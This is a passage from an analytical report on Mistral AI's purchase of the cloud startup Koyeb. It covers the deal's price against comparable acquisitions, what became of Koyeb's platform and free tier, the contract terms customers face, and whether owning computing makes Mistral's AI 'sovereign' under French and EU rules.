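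Serena had invested in both companies and probably did far better from Emmi, whose €15 million round it led in April 2025. Emmi sold for about 20 times the size of that round 13 months later. Koyeb sold for about four times the size of its 2023 round after more than two years, and Serena may have done little more than recover its money. The difference is probably because Mistral had fewer alternatives to Emmi. Plenty of companies know how to run containers on servers, but few research teams specialise in AI models of physics.

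Eigen AI is a closer comparison, because it also helps a cloud company get more out of its GPUs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Cloud Provider Nebius Agrees to Buy AI Startup for $643 Million* (2026), alumni of an AI lab at MIT were among its founders, and it makes open models from developers such as OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta run faster. Nebius agreed to pay about $98 million in cash, or 15% of the price, and the rest in 3.8 million of its own shares, which works out to $143 a share. Those shares have a market price and are much easier to sell than Mistral's, because Nebius is publicly traded.

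Eigen's price per person was about 18 times Koyeb's. Koyeb's software mostly puts idle GPUs to use, while Eigen's methods make a busy GPU produce more answers. When customers are waiting for GPUs, as they were in 2026, few sit idle and a cloud company can immediately sell extra output from the busy ones, so Eigen's work is worth more to it.

The size of the buyer's fleet also matters. At $60,000 per GPU, the cost implied by Mistral's loan, Nebius's $643 million would buy about 10,700 GPUs. A 5% improvement would add that much computing only in a fleet of more than 200,000 GPUs, so Nebius was either planning a fleet that large or expecting a much bigger improvement. Mistral had fewer GPUs to improve, but it needed far less from Koyeb because it was paying less than a twentieth of the price.

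## What became of Koyeb's platform and customers

In November 2026, nine months after the announcement, Koyeb was still selling computing under its own name at the same GPU prices. But its regular product updates had stopped, and Mistral had published almost nothing about what it was doing with the software.

### The promises of 17 February

Koyeb told customers that the platform would continue "without disruption". Customers on the Pro, Scale and Enterprise plans would keep their terms. Koyeb would still bill them directly and answer questions through its forum and in-app chat, and nobody would need a Mistral account. Koyeb said Mistral would not "immediately" receive customers' data and promised to tell them if that changed.

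The exception was the Starter plan, which had no monthly fee. Koyeb said it would soon close the plan to new customers, who would have to pay for Pro, at $29 a month, or a more expensive plan. Existing Starter customers could stay on theirs.

The promise that the entire team would be "fully dedicated" to Mistral Compute is hard to reconcile with the promise to keep Koyeb's platform running for existing customers, which also required staff. Both could be true only if Koyeb counted maintaining the platform as part of Mistral Compute.

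### Why the free tier ended, and who lost

According to Koyeb's *Pricing Frequently Asked Questions*, customers got one small web service and a small database for free. The web service had 512 megabytes of memory and a tenth of a virtual processor. Starter customers paid by the second for anything beyond the free allowance.

Koyeb had publicly defended free tiers for years. In August 2022 it published a tribute to the free tier that Heroku, an older hosting platform, was about to close. In October 2023, Koyeb's *Sustaining free compute in a hostile environment* explained that the company wanted people to start with a hobby project and pay once the project grew into a business. But Koyeb was already becoming less generous, and in February 2024 it replaced a $5.50 monthly credit with the free web service.

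The machines were probably not the main expense. Koyeb's cheapest paid instance cost $1.61 a month, so if a free one was worth twice as much, 10,000 of them would cost about $32,000 a month at list prices. The real cost was lower, because from March 2025 Koyeb let free instances sleep when idle.

Abuse takes up more of the staff's time. Free computing attracts spammers and cryptocurrency miners, and spam from one customer can get a provider's network addresses blocked for everyone. Koyeb checked each new customer's card with a temporary $29 hold, and validating an account could take three business days. Such checks also reject some honest users, who then ask for help. Koyeb called a free tier "operationally intensive" when it announced the change. That is a good reason to close one when the whole team is about to start work on another cloud.

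Smashing Magazine's *The End Of The Free Tier* (2024) suggests that companies drop free tiers once their product is mature or once they realise that free users aren't becoming paying ones. Koyeb may have had both reasons, and the sale added a third. An independent startup needs hobbyists because some of them later introduce its product to their employers. Mistral already sold to large companies, so it had less need for these introductions.

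The change hurt new users with small projects. Someone who wanted only the cheapest instance would now pay $29 a month instead of $1.61. In an example from Koyeb's pricing guide, a customer without a paid plan runs ten small instances all month for $64.28. On Pro, the same customer would pay $83.28, because the $29 fee includes only $10 of computing. The extra $19 would add only about 1% to the bill of a company running an H100 around the clock, which costs about $1,800 a month.

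It's unclear whether Koyeb ever removed the free Starter plan. According to its pricing guide in August 2026, new customers started on Pro but could downgrade to Starter at any time. If that was correct, anyone willing to pay for part of a month first could still get the free tier. But the page was probably out of date, since it also listed scale-to-zero as a planned feature 20 months after Koyeb launched it.

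### The platform after the deal

On 12 November 2026, Koyeb was still inviting new customers and offering startups up to $30,000 in credits. It listed the L40S and A100 GPUs at the same prices as in April, and still had ten data centres on three continents. The Pro plan's fee was the same as in *Pro and Scale Plans*, the December 2024 post that introduced it.

Product news stopped almost immediately after the deal. In the week of the announcement, Koyeb was still adding features, including manual control over the number of instances and command-line management of sandboxes (*Changelog #111*). Over the previous year, the changelogs listed on Koyeb's forum had appeared every 12 days on average, with a longest gap of nine weeks. In November, the newest one on the home page was from 27 February, 37 weeks earlier.

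The lack of announcements suggests that Koyeb was maintaining the platform rather than developing it, which fits the plan to move the whole team to Mistral Compute in March. Koyeb's engineers may have made improvements without announcing them, but customers could see few results from the company's promise to "double down" on inference, sandboxes and MCP servers.

The platform kept running. outages.live's *Koyeb* (2026) counts 36 incidents in the 90 days to 4 December, with a median length of nine minutes. The most recent ones all concern an API run by Cloudflare, and Koyeb's status page probably copies those notices automatically, so they are weak evidence that service was bad or that staff were still working on the platform.

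Koyeb's response to an incident on 29 September is better evidence of a working team. According to Pingoru's *Koyeb Outage History*, Koyeb wrote that a provider's failure had left its Washington region short of capacity and that it was trying to restore capacity. It marked the problem as resolved 28 minutes later. Customers had more trouble deploying new versions than keeping old ones online. Koyeb's *Notice history* lists 99.52% uptime for builds from May to July 2026, or about ten and a half hours of downtime, and no downtime for the API.

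According to the same history, Scaleway caused a 29-minute outage in Paris that June. Koyeb's founders used to work at Scaleway, which Koyeb calls its provider for the region. So Koyeb's Paris customers were still on rented machines, although Mistral had its own data centre nearby.

### How far the integration went

Companies can call an acquired business "integrated" after anything from a change of shareholders to a full merger of products. The table lists five degrees of integration.

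| Degree | What it means here | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same owner | Mistral owns Koyeb's shares | Very likely since spring 2026 |
| Same team | Koyeb's staff work on Mistral's cloud | Likely, as planned for March 2026 |
| Shared login and billing | One account and one bill cover both services | No sign of either |
| Shared software | Mistral's cloud runs Koyeb's code | Unclear |
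| One product | Koyeb's platform is available only as part of Mistral Compute | No, Koyeb still had its own brand and website in November |

The evidence goes no further than the second degree, and most of it is the announced plan. The founders were due to join Lacroix's engineering team, but neither company appears to have announced their jobs there. As of August, Yann Léger's latest post on Koyeb's blog was the one about the deal.

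Koyeb and Mistral AI clearly had separate accounts. The April version of Koyeb's *Accounts* guide describes Koyeb's own sign-up page. Mistral AI's *Create your organization* guide lists as requirements a Mistral account and either a credit card or a billing account at Amazon or Microsoft.

Mistral's engineers could use Koyeb's scheduler inside their own cloud before the companies share customer accounts, and without any customer noticing. Koyeb's separate website is therefore little evidence about the fourth degree, shared software. Mistral's own publications don't help much either. Mistral welcomed Emmi AI in a post in May, but none of its headlines up to late August mentions Koyeb.

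### Mistral's five uses for Koyeb

Mistral had named five uses for Koyeb's technology and team. By December it had launched products related to most of them, but there was no public evidence that any of these products used Koyeb's code. In the table, "unclear" means that Koyeb's software would plausibly be useful for what Mistral launched, and "none" means that Mistral had launched nothing related to that use.

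| Use | What Mistral launched or reported | Evidence of Koyeb's role |
|---|---|---|
| Building Mistral Compute | The first outside customers, in March 2026 | Unclear |
| Sandboxes and MCP servers | Remote coding agents and custom MCP connectors | Unclear |
| On-premises deployment | OCR 4, a document-reading model that customers can host themselves | None, as hosting one model doesn't require a platform like Koyeb's |
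| Getting more out of each GPU | No figures on how busy its GPUs are | None |
| Scaling inference | The Priority Tier and a choice of region | Unclear |

Koyeb probably doesn't deserve credit for the first version of the cloud, since Mistral AI had early software working before the deal and took on its first outside customers just as Koyeb's staff were due to arrive. Koyeb's engineers had enough time to contribute to later features, such as the Priority Tier of August 2026. But any company that serves models at scale needs to direct requests and add capacity, and Mistral could have built those features without Koyeb's code.

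Koyeb already helped its users deploy Mistral's models before the deal, according to TechCrunch's article *France's Mistral AI buys startup Koyeb in first acquisition*, so the models running on Koyeb would not be evidence that the acquisition had changed the platform.

On the other hand, Mistral's silence is weak evidence that it isn't using the code. Its cloud page mentions Slurm because customers submit jobs through it, but customers never see the program that starts a sandbox. An engineering post about that layer, or a job advertisement asking for experience with Koyeb's unusual combination of Nomad and Cloud Hypervisor, would be much more informative than another feature similar to Koyeb's.

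### What a customer should check

The sale gives customers no special right to leave. Under Koyeb's services agreement, dated June 2024 and still posted two years later, a change of control doesn't affect the contract. Koyeb may also transfer the contract to any company it chooses, including Mistral, while a customer needs Koyeb's written consent to transfer it.

Most programs should be easy to move off Koyeb, because a standard container runs on almost any cloud. Customers who give Koyeb only source code would first need to check that it builds elsewhere. Customers would also have to set up scaling rules, private network addresses and domain settings again. Programs that create sandboxes through Koyeb's library need new code and would take the longest to move.

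Koyeb makes no specific backups of customers' content and keeps it for seven days after a contract ends, during which the customer can ask for one free copy. European customers may have longer, because the EU's Data Act, which took effect for cloud services in September 2025, generally requires at least 30 days for retrieving data. Copying everything before cancelling is still safer, because Koyeb excludes liability for lost data and limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous six months, or $174 for someone who paid only the Pro fee.

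Koyeb can raise the price of a plan if it gives 30 days' notice, so its promise that nothing would change for existing customers doesn't guarantee their current prices. For example, it has never charged for outbound data, but has said it will eventually bill $0.04 per gigabyte above 100 gigabytes a month. A customer sending 1,000 gigabytes a month would then pay $36 more each month.

Customers have less protection against changes to features than to prices, because Koyeb can change features without notice. The agreement sets no notice period for closing the platform. French law requires reasonable notice to end an open-ended contract, but a customer with a large application may need longer than a court would consider reasonable. Notices count as delivered when Koyeb sends them through its support platform, so a customer who doesn't check messages there could miss one.

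Koyeb's *Data Processing Agreement* (2021), which was still on the website in April 2026, is also relevant to customers who handle personal data. It lists the outside companies that Koyeb uses, including Google, Amazon and Scaleway, but not Mistral. Mistral's absence is only weak evidence that it had no role, because the list also omits Vultr, a cloud company that Koyeb announced as a partner in 2025.

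Koyeb must notify customers in writing before adding a subcontractor and give them at least seven days to object. But the engineers who can access customers' data could become Mistral employees even if the data stays on the same servers. Koyeb's answer of "Not immediately" covers only data transfers, so customers with strict privacy rules may need to ask who employs the people with access.

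## Does owning the cloud make Mistral full-stack and sovereign?

Mistral says its cloud business makes it "full-stack" and gives customers "sovereignty" over their AI. Koyeb's software is relevant to both claims because it is the layer between Mistral's servers and the programs customers run on them.

### Where the stack ends

In September 2026 Mistral AI described itself as the only AI company in the world building the full stack of open-weight models, computing and products. The word "only" is hard to defend. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, runs a large cloud and sells AI products. Google does all three too, and designs its own AI chips, which Mistral doesn't.

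Mistral AI depends on other companies for parts of its stack. Nvidia designs the GPUs, and Mistral said at the launch of Mistral Compute that it would follow Nvidia's reference designs for the systems around them. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the company buys servers and connects them, but depends on partners for the buildings, transformers and cooling. He added that Mistral could not yet offer a fully integrated model.

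Mistral owns the middle of the stack, from the servers to the business applications. Buying Koyeb filled a gap within that range but didn't extend it in either direction.

Mensch also told the inquiry why Mistral had started with models and then moved down to the cloud. He argued that hosting and virtual machines have thin margins, so a company that starts there with few customers has no chance of reaching a large scale. A company that starts with high-margin AI, he said, can use the profits to build the lower-margin layers later. Koyeb's history fits his argument, as it still had only about 16 people after six years in hosting. But starting with hosting can work, even if it is difficult. OVHcloud, a French company that grew out of ordinary web hosting, has sales of more than €1 billion a year.

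### What sovereignty means

AI sovereignty is a country's or organization's control over the data, models and computing its AI depends on. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) quotes a definition of the EU's digital sovereignty as the ability to act with "strategic independence" while staying connected to the rest of the world. A buyer can't tell from either definition what to check. The buyer needs to ask at least five separate questions, and a provider can do well on one but badly on another.

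| Question | The risk | Mistral Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the data? | Local authorities seize them | Mistral's announced sites are in Europe, but subcontractors elsewhere may receive some data |
| Whose law applies to the provider? | A foreign government demands data or stops the service | Mainly French and EU law, with some exposure to US law |
| Who owns the provider? | A foreign company buys it or puts pressure on it | A French company with many American and some Asian investors |
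| Who supplies the parts? | A supplier stops delivering | Nvidia supplies the GPUs |
| Can the customer leave? | The provider raises prices or closes the service | Easily with open-weight models, less easily with proprietary ones or long contracts |

Mistral AI has its own list of four dimensions of sovereignty: data should stay within the customer's boundaries, the customer should be able to control and adapt the models, computing should be private and predictable, and the customer should be able to control and audit the finished systems. These all concern the customer's power over its own AI. They don't cover who owns Mistral, which governments can give it orders or who makes its chips. An American company could satisfy all four by installing an open-weight model on a customer's own servers. That would be enough for many businesses, but a defence ministry probably needs more.

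The legal question worries European buyers most, largely because of the CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018. It lets American authorities with a warrant or similar order demand data from any provider under US jurisdiction. The law firm William Fry notes that it covers US companies wherever they store the data, so it still applies to a server in Paris if Amazon runs it. The Act only covers access to data, and the US government would need other powers, such as sanctions or export controls, to shut down a service.

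French ownership reduces but doesn't remove a customer's exposure to the US CLOUD Act. US courts can apply the law to a foreign company that does enough business there, and Mistral has American operations. Customers can protect stored data by encrypting it and keeping the key. But a model normally has to process readable text, so the provider's machines hold that text at least briefly.

### Three hard cases

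The five questions are easiest to tell apart when a service mixes countries.

**A Chinese model served from France.** Mistral has said it will host GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai has published. Mistral runs its own copy, so Z.ai can't monitor it or switch it off, and Mistral AI (2026) promises the same regional controls as for its own models. Customers can also switch providers easily, since any other host can run the same weights. But they still depend on Z.ai's choices in training the model, and Z.ai could decline to publish the next version's weights. Mensch argued to the Assemblée nationale that models influence language, culture and even how programs are written, and that without its own models Europe would import American and Chinese biases. By his standard, this service is only partly sovereign, though that may not matter for tasks such as sorting invoices.

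**A Mistral model on Microsoft's cloud.** Several American clouds, including Microsoft's Azure, offer Mistral's models, and Mistral AI's *Cloud* guide also lists the French provider Outscale. The same model can therefore be under US law on one cloud and French law on another. On Azure, Microsoft handles the data and must obey American orders to hand it over. This remains largely true even if Azure uses GPUs in one of Mistral's French data centres, because the customer is still Microsoft's. The disconnected version that Microsoft and Mistral announced in July 2026 runs on the customer's own premises without a link to Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft has no data to hand over, although the customer still needs Microsoft for updates.

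An application in Koyeb's Washington region has a French provider, but US authorities can go directly to the data centre's operator, so French ownership is little help to a European customer. The same deployment keeps an American customer's data in the US. European customers can avoid the problem by choosing one of Koyeb's European regions. In Paris, Koyeb's provider was Scaleway, another French company.

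### How European providers compare

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) turns these questions into a procurement test. It has eight objectives, including legal protection, the supply chain and the ease of switching providers, and rates providers on each from SEAL-0 (no sovereignty) to SEAL-4 (full sovereignty). The buyer sets a minimum level for every objective and rejects any bid that misses one, so excellent encryption can't make up for a foreign owner. A weighted score then helps to rank the remaining bids. The supply chain has the largest weight, at 20%. Legal protection counts for 10%, partly because the procurement procedure already includes legal safeguards.

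The European Commission first used the test in a tender worth up to €180 million over six years. Four bidders won contracts in April 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026).

| Winner | Level |
|---|---|
| Scaleway (France) | SEAL-3 |
| STACKIT (Germany) | SEAL-3 |
| Post Telecom (Luxembourg) with OVHcloud and Clever Cloud | SEAL-3 |
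| Proximus (Belgium) with S3NS, Clarence and Mistral | SEAL-2 |

Mistral was in the only winning group that didn't reach SEAL-3, probably because the group's service runs on Google Cloud technology provided by S3NS, a joint venture of Thales and Google. The rating covers the group's whole offer, so it isn't a rating of Mistral Compute. But it means that a French model doesn't make the cloud it runs on more sovereign.

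Post Telecom's group is the most interesting comparison for the Koyeb deal. Clever Cloud, a French company, does much the same job as Koyeb, and OVHcloud has the data centres. They reached SEAL-3 as partners, without an acquisition. But the Commission gave a lot of weight to fully managed platforms and a good experience for developers, and Mistral was weak in both before it bought Koyeb.

None of the winners reached SEAL-4, which requires an EU supply chain from chips to software. The tender was also small: it pays at most €30 million a year, shared among four groups, while Mistral alone was aiming for about $1 billion in annual revenue.

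### French rules and the proposed EU law

France has a stricter standard called SecNumCloud, which its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to individual cloud services. Besides passing technical checks, a provider must limit non-EU shareholders to 24% each and 39% in total. Since 2024, French law has required government bodies to protect particularly sensitive data from foreign access when they use a commercial cloud.

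In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would create four assurance levels for public buyers. The table combines summaries from Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, William Fry and Inside Global Tech (2026) with the Commission's demand estimates, as reported by Agence Europe.

| Level | Main requirement | Share of public uses | Could a US-owned provider qualify? |
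|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU establishment, data kept in the EU and basic safeguards | 70% | Generally yes |
| 2 | More protection against influence from outside the EU | 20% | Yes, if it can show there is no foreign interference |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with exceptions for approved countries | 9% | No |
| 4 | EU control without exceptions, a high security certificate and control over all software components | 1% | No |

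The shares are rough because the Commission based them on discussions with only three public authorities. If they are right, European ownership would protect Mistral from American competitors in just 10% of public uses. Mensch told the inquiry that public buyers account for about 20% of Mistral's software revenue. The law would therefore directly affect only a small part of its current business.

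Level 4 would be difficult even for Mistral, which would have to show that no foreign company effectively controls the design or maintenance of its software. Nvidia's GPUs need Nvidia's drivers, and Koyeb built its platform around Nomad, from the American company HashiCorp. Mistral could probably replace Nomad or maintain its own version, but it can't do either with Nvidia's drivers while it uses Nvidia's chips.

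Critics attack the proposal from opposite sides. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, gives the objection of the CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European providers grow. Open Future has the better case, because 90% of public uses could be open to American companies. The draft favours European providers at the higher levels, but LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) warns that this advantage may disappear from the final text. The law was still a proposal in November 2026, so Mistral can't yet count on it to bring in customers.

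### The argument for owning a cloud

Mistral's strategy, including the purchase of Koyeb, depends on five premises:

1. European customers want AI that the United States can't control.
2. They will pay for it.
3. A model company must own its computing to offer it.
4. Owning the platform software is better than licensing it.
5. Mistral can raise enough capital.

**Customers want AI outside US control.** The best evidence came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had to disable the models for everyone. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted them about three weeks later.

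In *Dependance Day ?* (2026), the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, the French government's advisory council on AI, calls this a real "kill switch" and cites two earlier cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services when the US sanctioned him. The council considers a long, large-scale cut-off of ordinary cloud services unlikely, but it no longer treats the threat as hypothetical.

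The June ban is a better argument for open weights than for Mistral's data centres. Anyone running an open-weight model on a server outside American control could have kept using it. The council also notes that American companies' data centres in France would not prevent a cut-off.

Actual purchases are less encouraging for Mistral. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has hardly changed since. Although Europeans were already worried about American law in those years, most still chose American clouds.

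Mistral has European customers, but it isn't clear that they will pay extra for sovereignty. The company earns about 75% of its revenue in Europe, according to Mensch, and five large companies have committed to its future computing capacity. *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a company forecast of $80 million in monthly revenue by the end of the year. Some customers may have chosen Mistral for its prices, its engineers' help or the option of running models in their own buildings.

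The best evidence would be a customer paying more to run an open model on Mistral Compute than on an American cloud. Mistral hasn't published such a comparison. Mensch complained that demand was growing too slowly and asked for more public orders to make it predictable.

A model company does not have to own its computing. Most of Mistral's customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments, and Outscale can host the models under French law. A smaller Mistral could have sold licences and left the servers to European cloud companies.

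Owning the computing does bring in more money, however. Mensch told the inquiry that 1 gigawatt of capacity costs about $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, and can bring in about $20 billion a year. That 50% gross margin would help pay for training models. If Mistral rented the GPUs, their owner would keep part of the margin and could put other customers first when chips were scarce. Owning them can therefore help Mistral earn more and plan better, but this doesn't show that Mistral must own them, and it is more a business reason than a sovereignty one.

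Mensch's margin depends on customers filling the capacity. If only half of it earned money, revenue would drop to $10 billion and just cover the cost.

**Owning the platform software is better than licensing it.** Mensch described much of the cloud as knowing how to run open-source software. If he is right, the expertise of Koyeb's engineers was worth more to Mistral than exclusive rights to their code. Mistral could have licensed the code, but an American company could then have bought Koyeb and changed the terms. Buying Koyeb for an estimated €24 million removed that risk and brought in the engineers. The partnership between OVHcloud and Clever Cloud shows that ownership isn't necessary, but it was worthwhile at this price.

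**Mistral can raise enough capital.** Mistral has raised about €5.8 billion (roughly $6.7 billion) from investors since 2023. Mensch puts the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion, so that would pay for less than 14% of one, even if Mistral had spent nothing on research. It planned to spend €1 billion on research in 2026 alone. Lenders and large customers will have to provide most of the rest. The schedule may already have slipped. In May, Mensch gave 2029 as the target date for 1 gigawatt, but in August the company said 2030.

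American companies spend far more, $1 trillion a year according to Mensch. At that rate, they spend the cost of Mistral's gigawatt in less than three weeks. Mistral doesn't have to match them to make a profit, because it only needs enough capacity for its own customers. But if Europe needs 400 gigawatts, as Mensch also claimed, Mistral's target would supply 0.25% of that.

That forecast deserves some scepticism. Mensch assumed €10,000 of AI spending a year for each of 400 million Europeans, which comes to €4 trillion, but he gave a total of €8 trillion. Earlier in the same hearing, he estimated that AI spending would reach the equivalent of 10% of Europe's payroll in three to four years, or about €1 trillion. The range is too wide to be much use for planning data centres, and Mensch has an interest in high estimates.

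### What Mistral does not control

Mistral's dependence on Nvidia is the most obvious weakness in its claim to sovereignty. The US already restricts exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, and it could do the same to Europe. Mensch conceded that Europe can't compete in AI without foreign suppliers, and told the Assemblée nationale to think of sovereignty as a path. Owning the hardware helps, because installed GPUs would keep working after an export ban, while an American company can cut off access overnight to a model it hosts. A ban would still stop Mistral from expanding, and its existing chips would gradually become outdated.

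Mensch's other answer is that Europe has more bargaining power if it also sells technology that others need. ASML is a strong example, because chipmakers need its machines to produce Nvidia's GPUs. But only governments could use ASML's exports in a trade dispute, and Mistral can't be sure they would do so to protect its chip supply. Koyeb's experience with Tenstorrent chips could make Mistral less dependent on Nvidia, but Tenstorrent is also a North American company.

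Mistral's American shareholders are a weaker objection to its sovereignty. Mensch said that American venture capital firms owned less than 30% of the company, and a minority shareholder can't normally order a company to hand over data or stop a service. He also said that Mistral had turned down offers to buy it, and that he would have preferred European investors but there weren't any.

Mistral's total non-EU ownership could still matter for SecNumCloud. The 30% figure leaves out industrial investors such as Nvidia and dates from before Samsung led the September round. British funds also count as non-EU investors. Mistral hasn't published a full breakdown, and the non-EU share may be close to the 39% limit or above it. Mistral also plans to list on the stock market eventually, which would make its ownership harder to control.

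The Microsoft deal is a more serious problem for Mistral's claim to offer an alternative. In June, a month before the deal, the French advisory council warned that French data centres would not strengthen sovereignty if they mainly served American giants.

In *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?*, Patience (2026) compares Microsoft to an anchor tenant, the large customer whose rent makes a new building possible. On that view, Microsoft helps pay for capacity that Mistral owns and can later rent to Europeans. This is a reasonable trade if Microsoft takes a minority of the GPUs and leaves while those GPUs are still useful. But Patience also reports that the commitment follows the production of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and is not a fixed multi-year contract, so Mistral may have less certainty than an anchor tenant would provide. Microsoft treats Mistral as one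 of several model suppliers, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Weaker models and a change of business

Mistral's models are less capable than those of the leading American companies. Szczepanski (2026), in *Mistral AI*, argues that the company turns this into a commercial advantage by selling local deployment and control over data. This approach works for tasks where a good model is enough, such as reading documents, but less well where the strongest model has a clear advantage, such as finding security flaws.

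Mensch disputed this at the inquiry, saying that Mistral's models could find all the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had cited as Mythos's discoveries. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a flaw is much easier to find once someone has shown that it exists. A fair test would use code whose flaws nobody had yet found.

Hosting GLM-5.2 is a sensible hedge in case customers prefer another developer's model. But the more computing Mistral devotes to other companies' models, the more it becomes an ordinary cloud provider.

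FW.MEDIA's article *Avec 3 milliards d'euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) argues that Mistral has moved from researching models to finding land, securing electricity and replacing GPUs before they become obsolete. Controlling more layers gives Mistral a larger market, but also more costs, competitors and dependencies. French Tech Journal defends the plan for 1 gigawatt and complains that each piece of Mistral news sets off more European pessimism.

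Both have a point. Mistral has been open about its ambitions since June 2025, when it said that making AI widely available required it to provide tools "from infrastructure up". Its €1 billion research budget also suggests that it has not given up on models. But a cloud company has reasons to keep customers from leaving, and these can conflict with Mistral's original purpose of giving models away.

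The company's two models on Microsoft's platform leave customers dependent on Mistral to different degrees. Medium 3.5 is open-weight, so a customer unhappy with Mistral can run it elsewhere. OCR 4, which reads documents, is proprietary. Customers can install it on their own servers, but they need Mistral's permission to keep using it.
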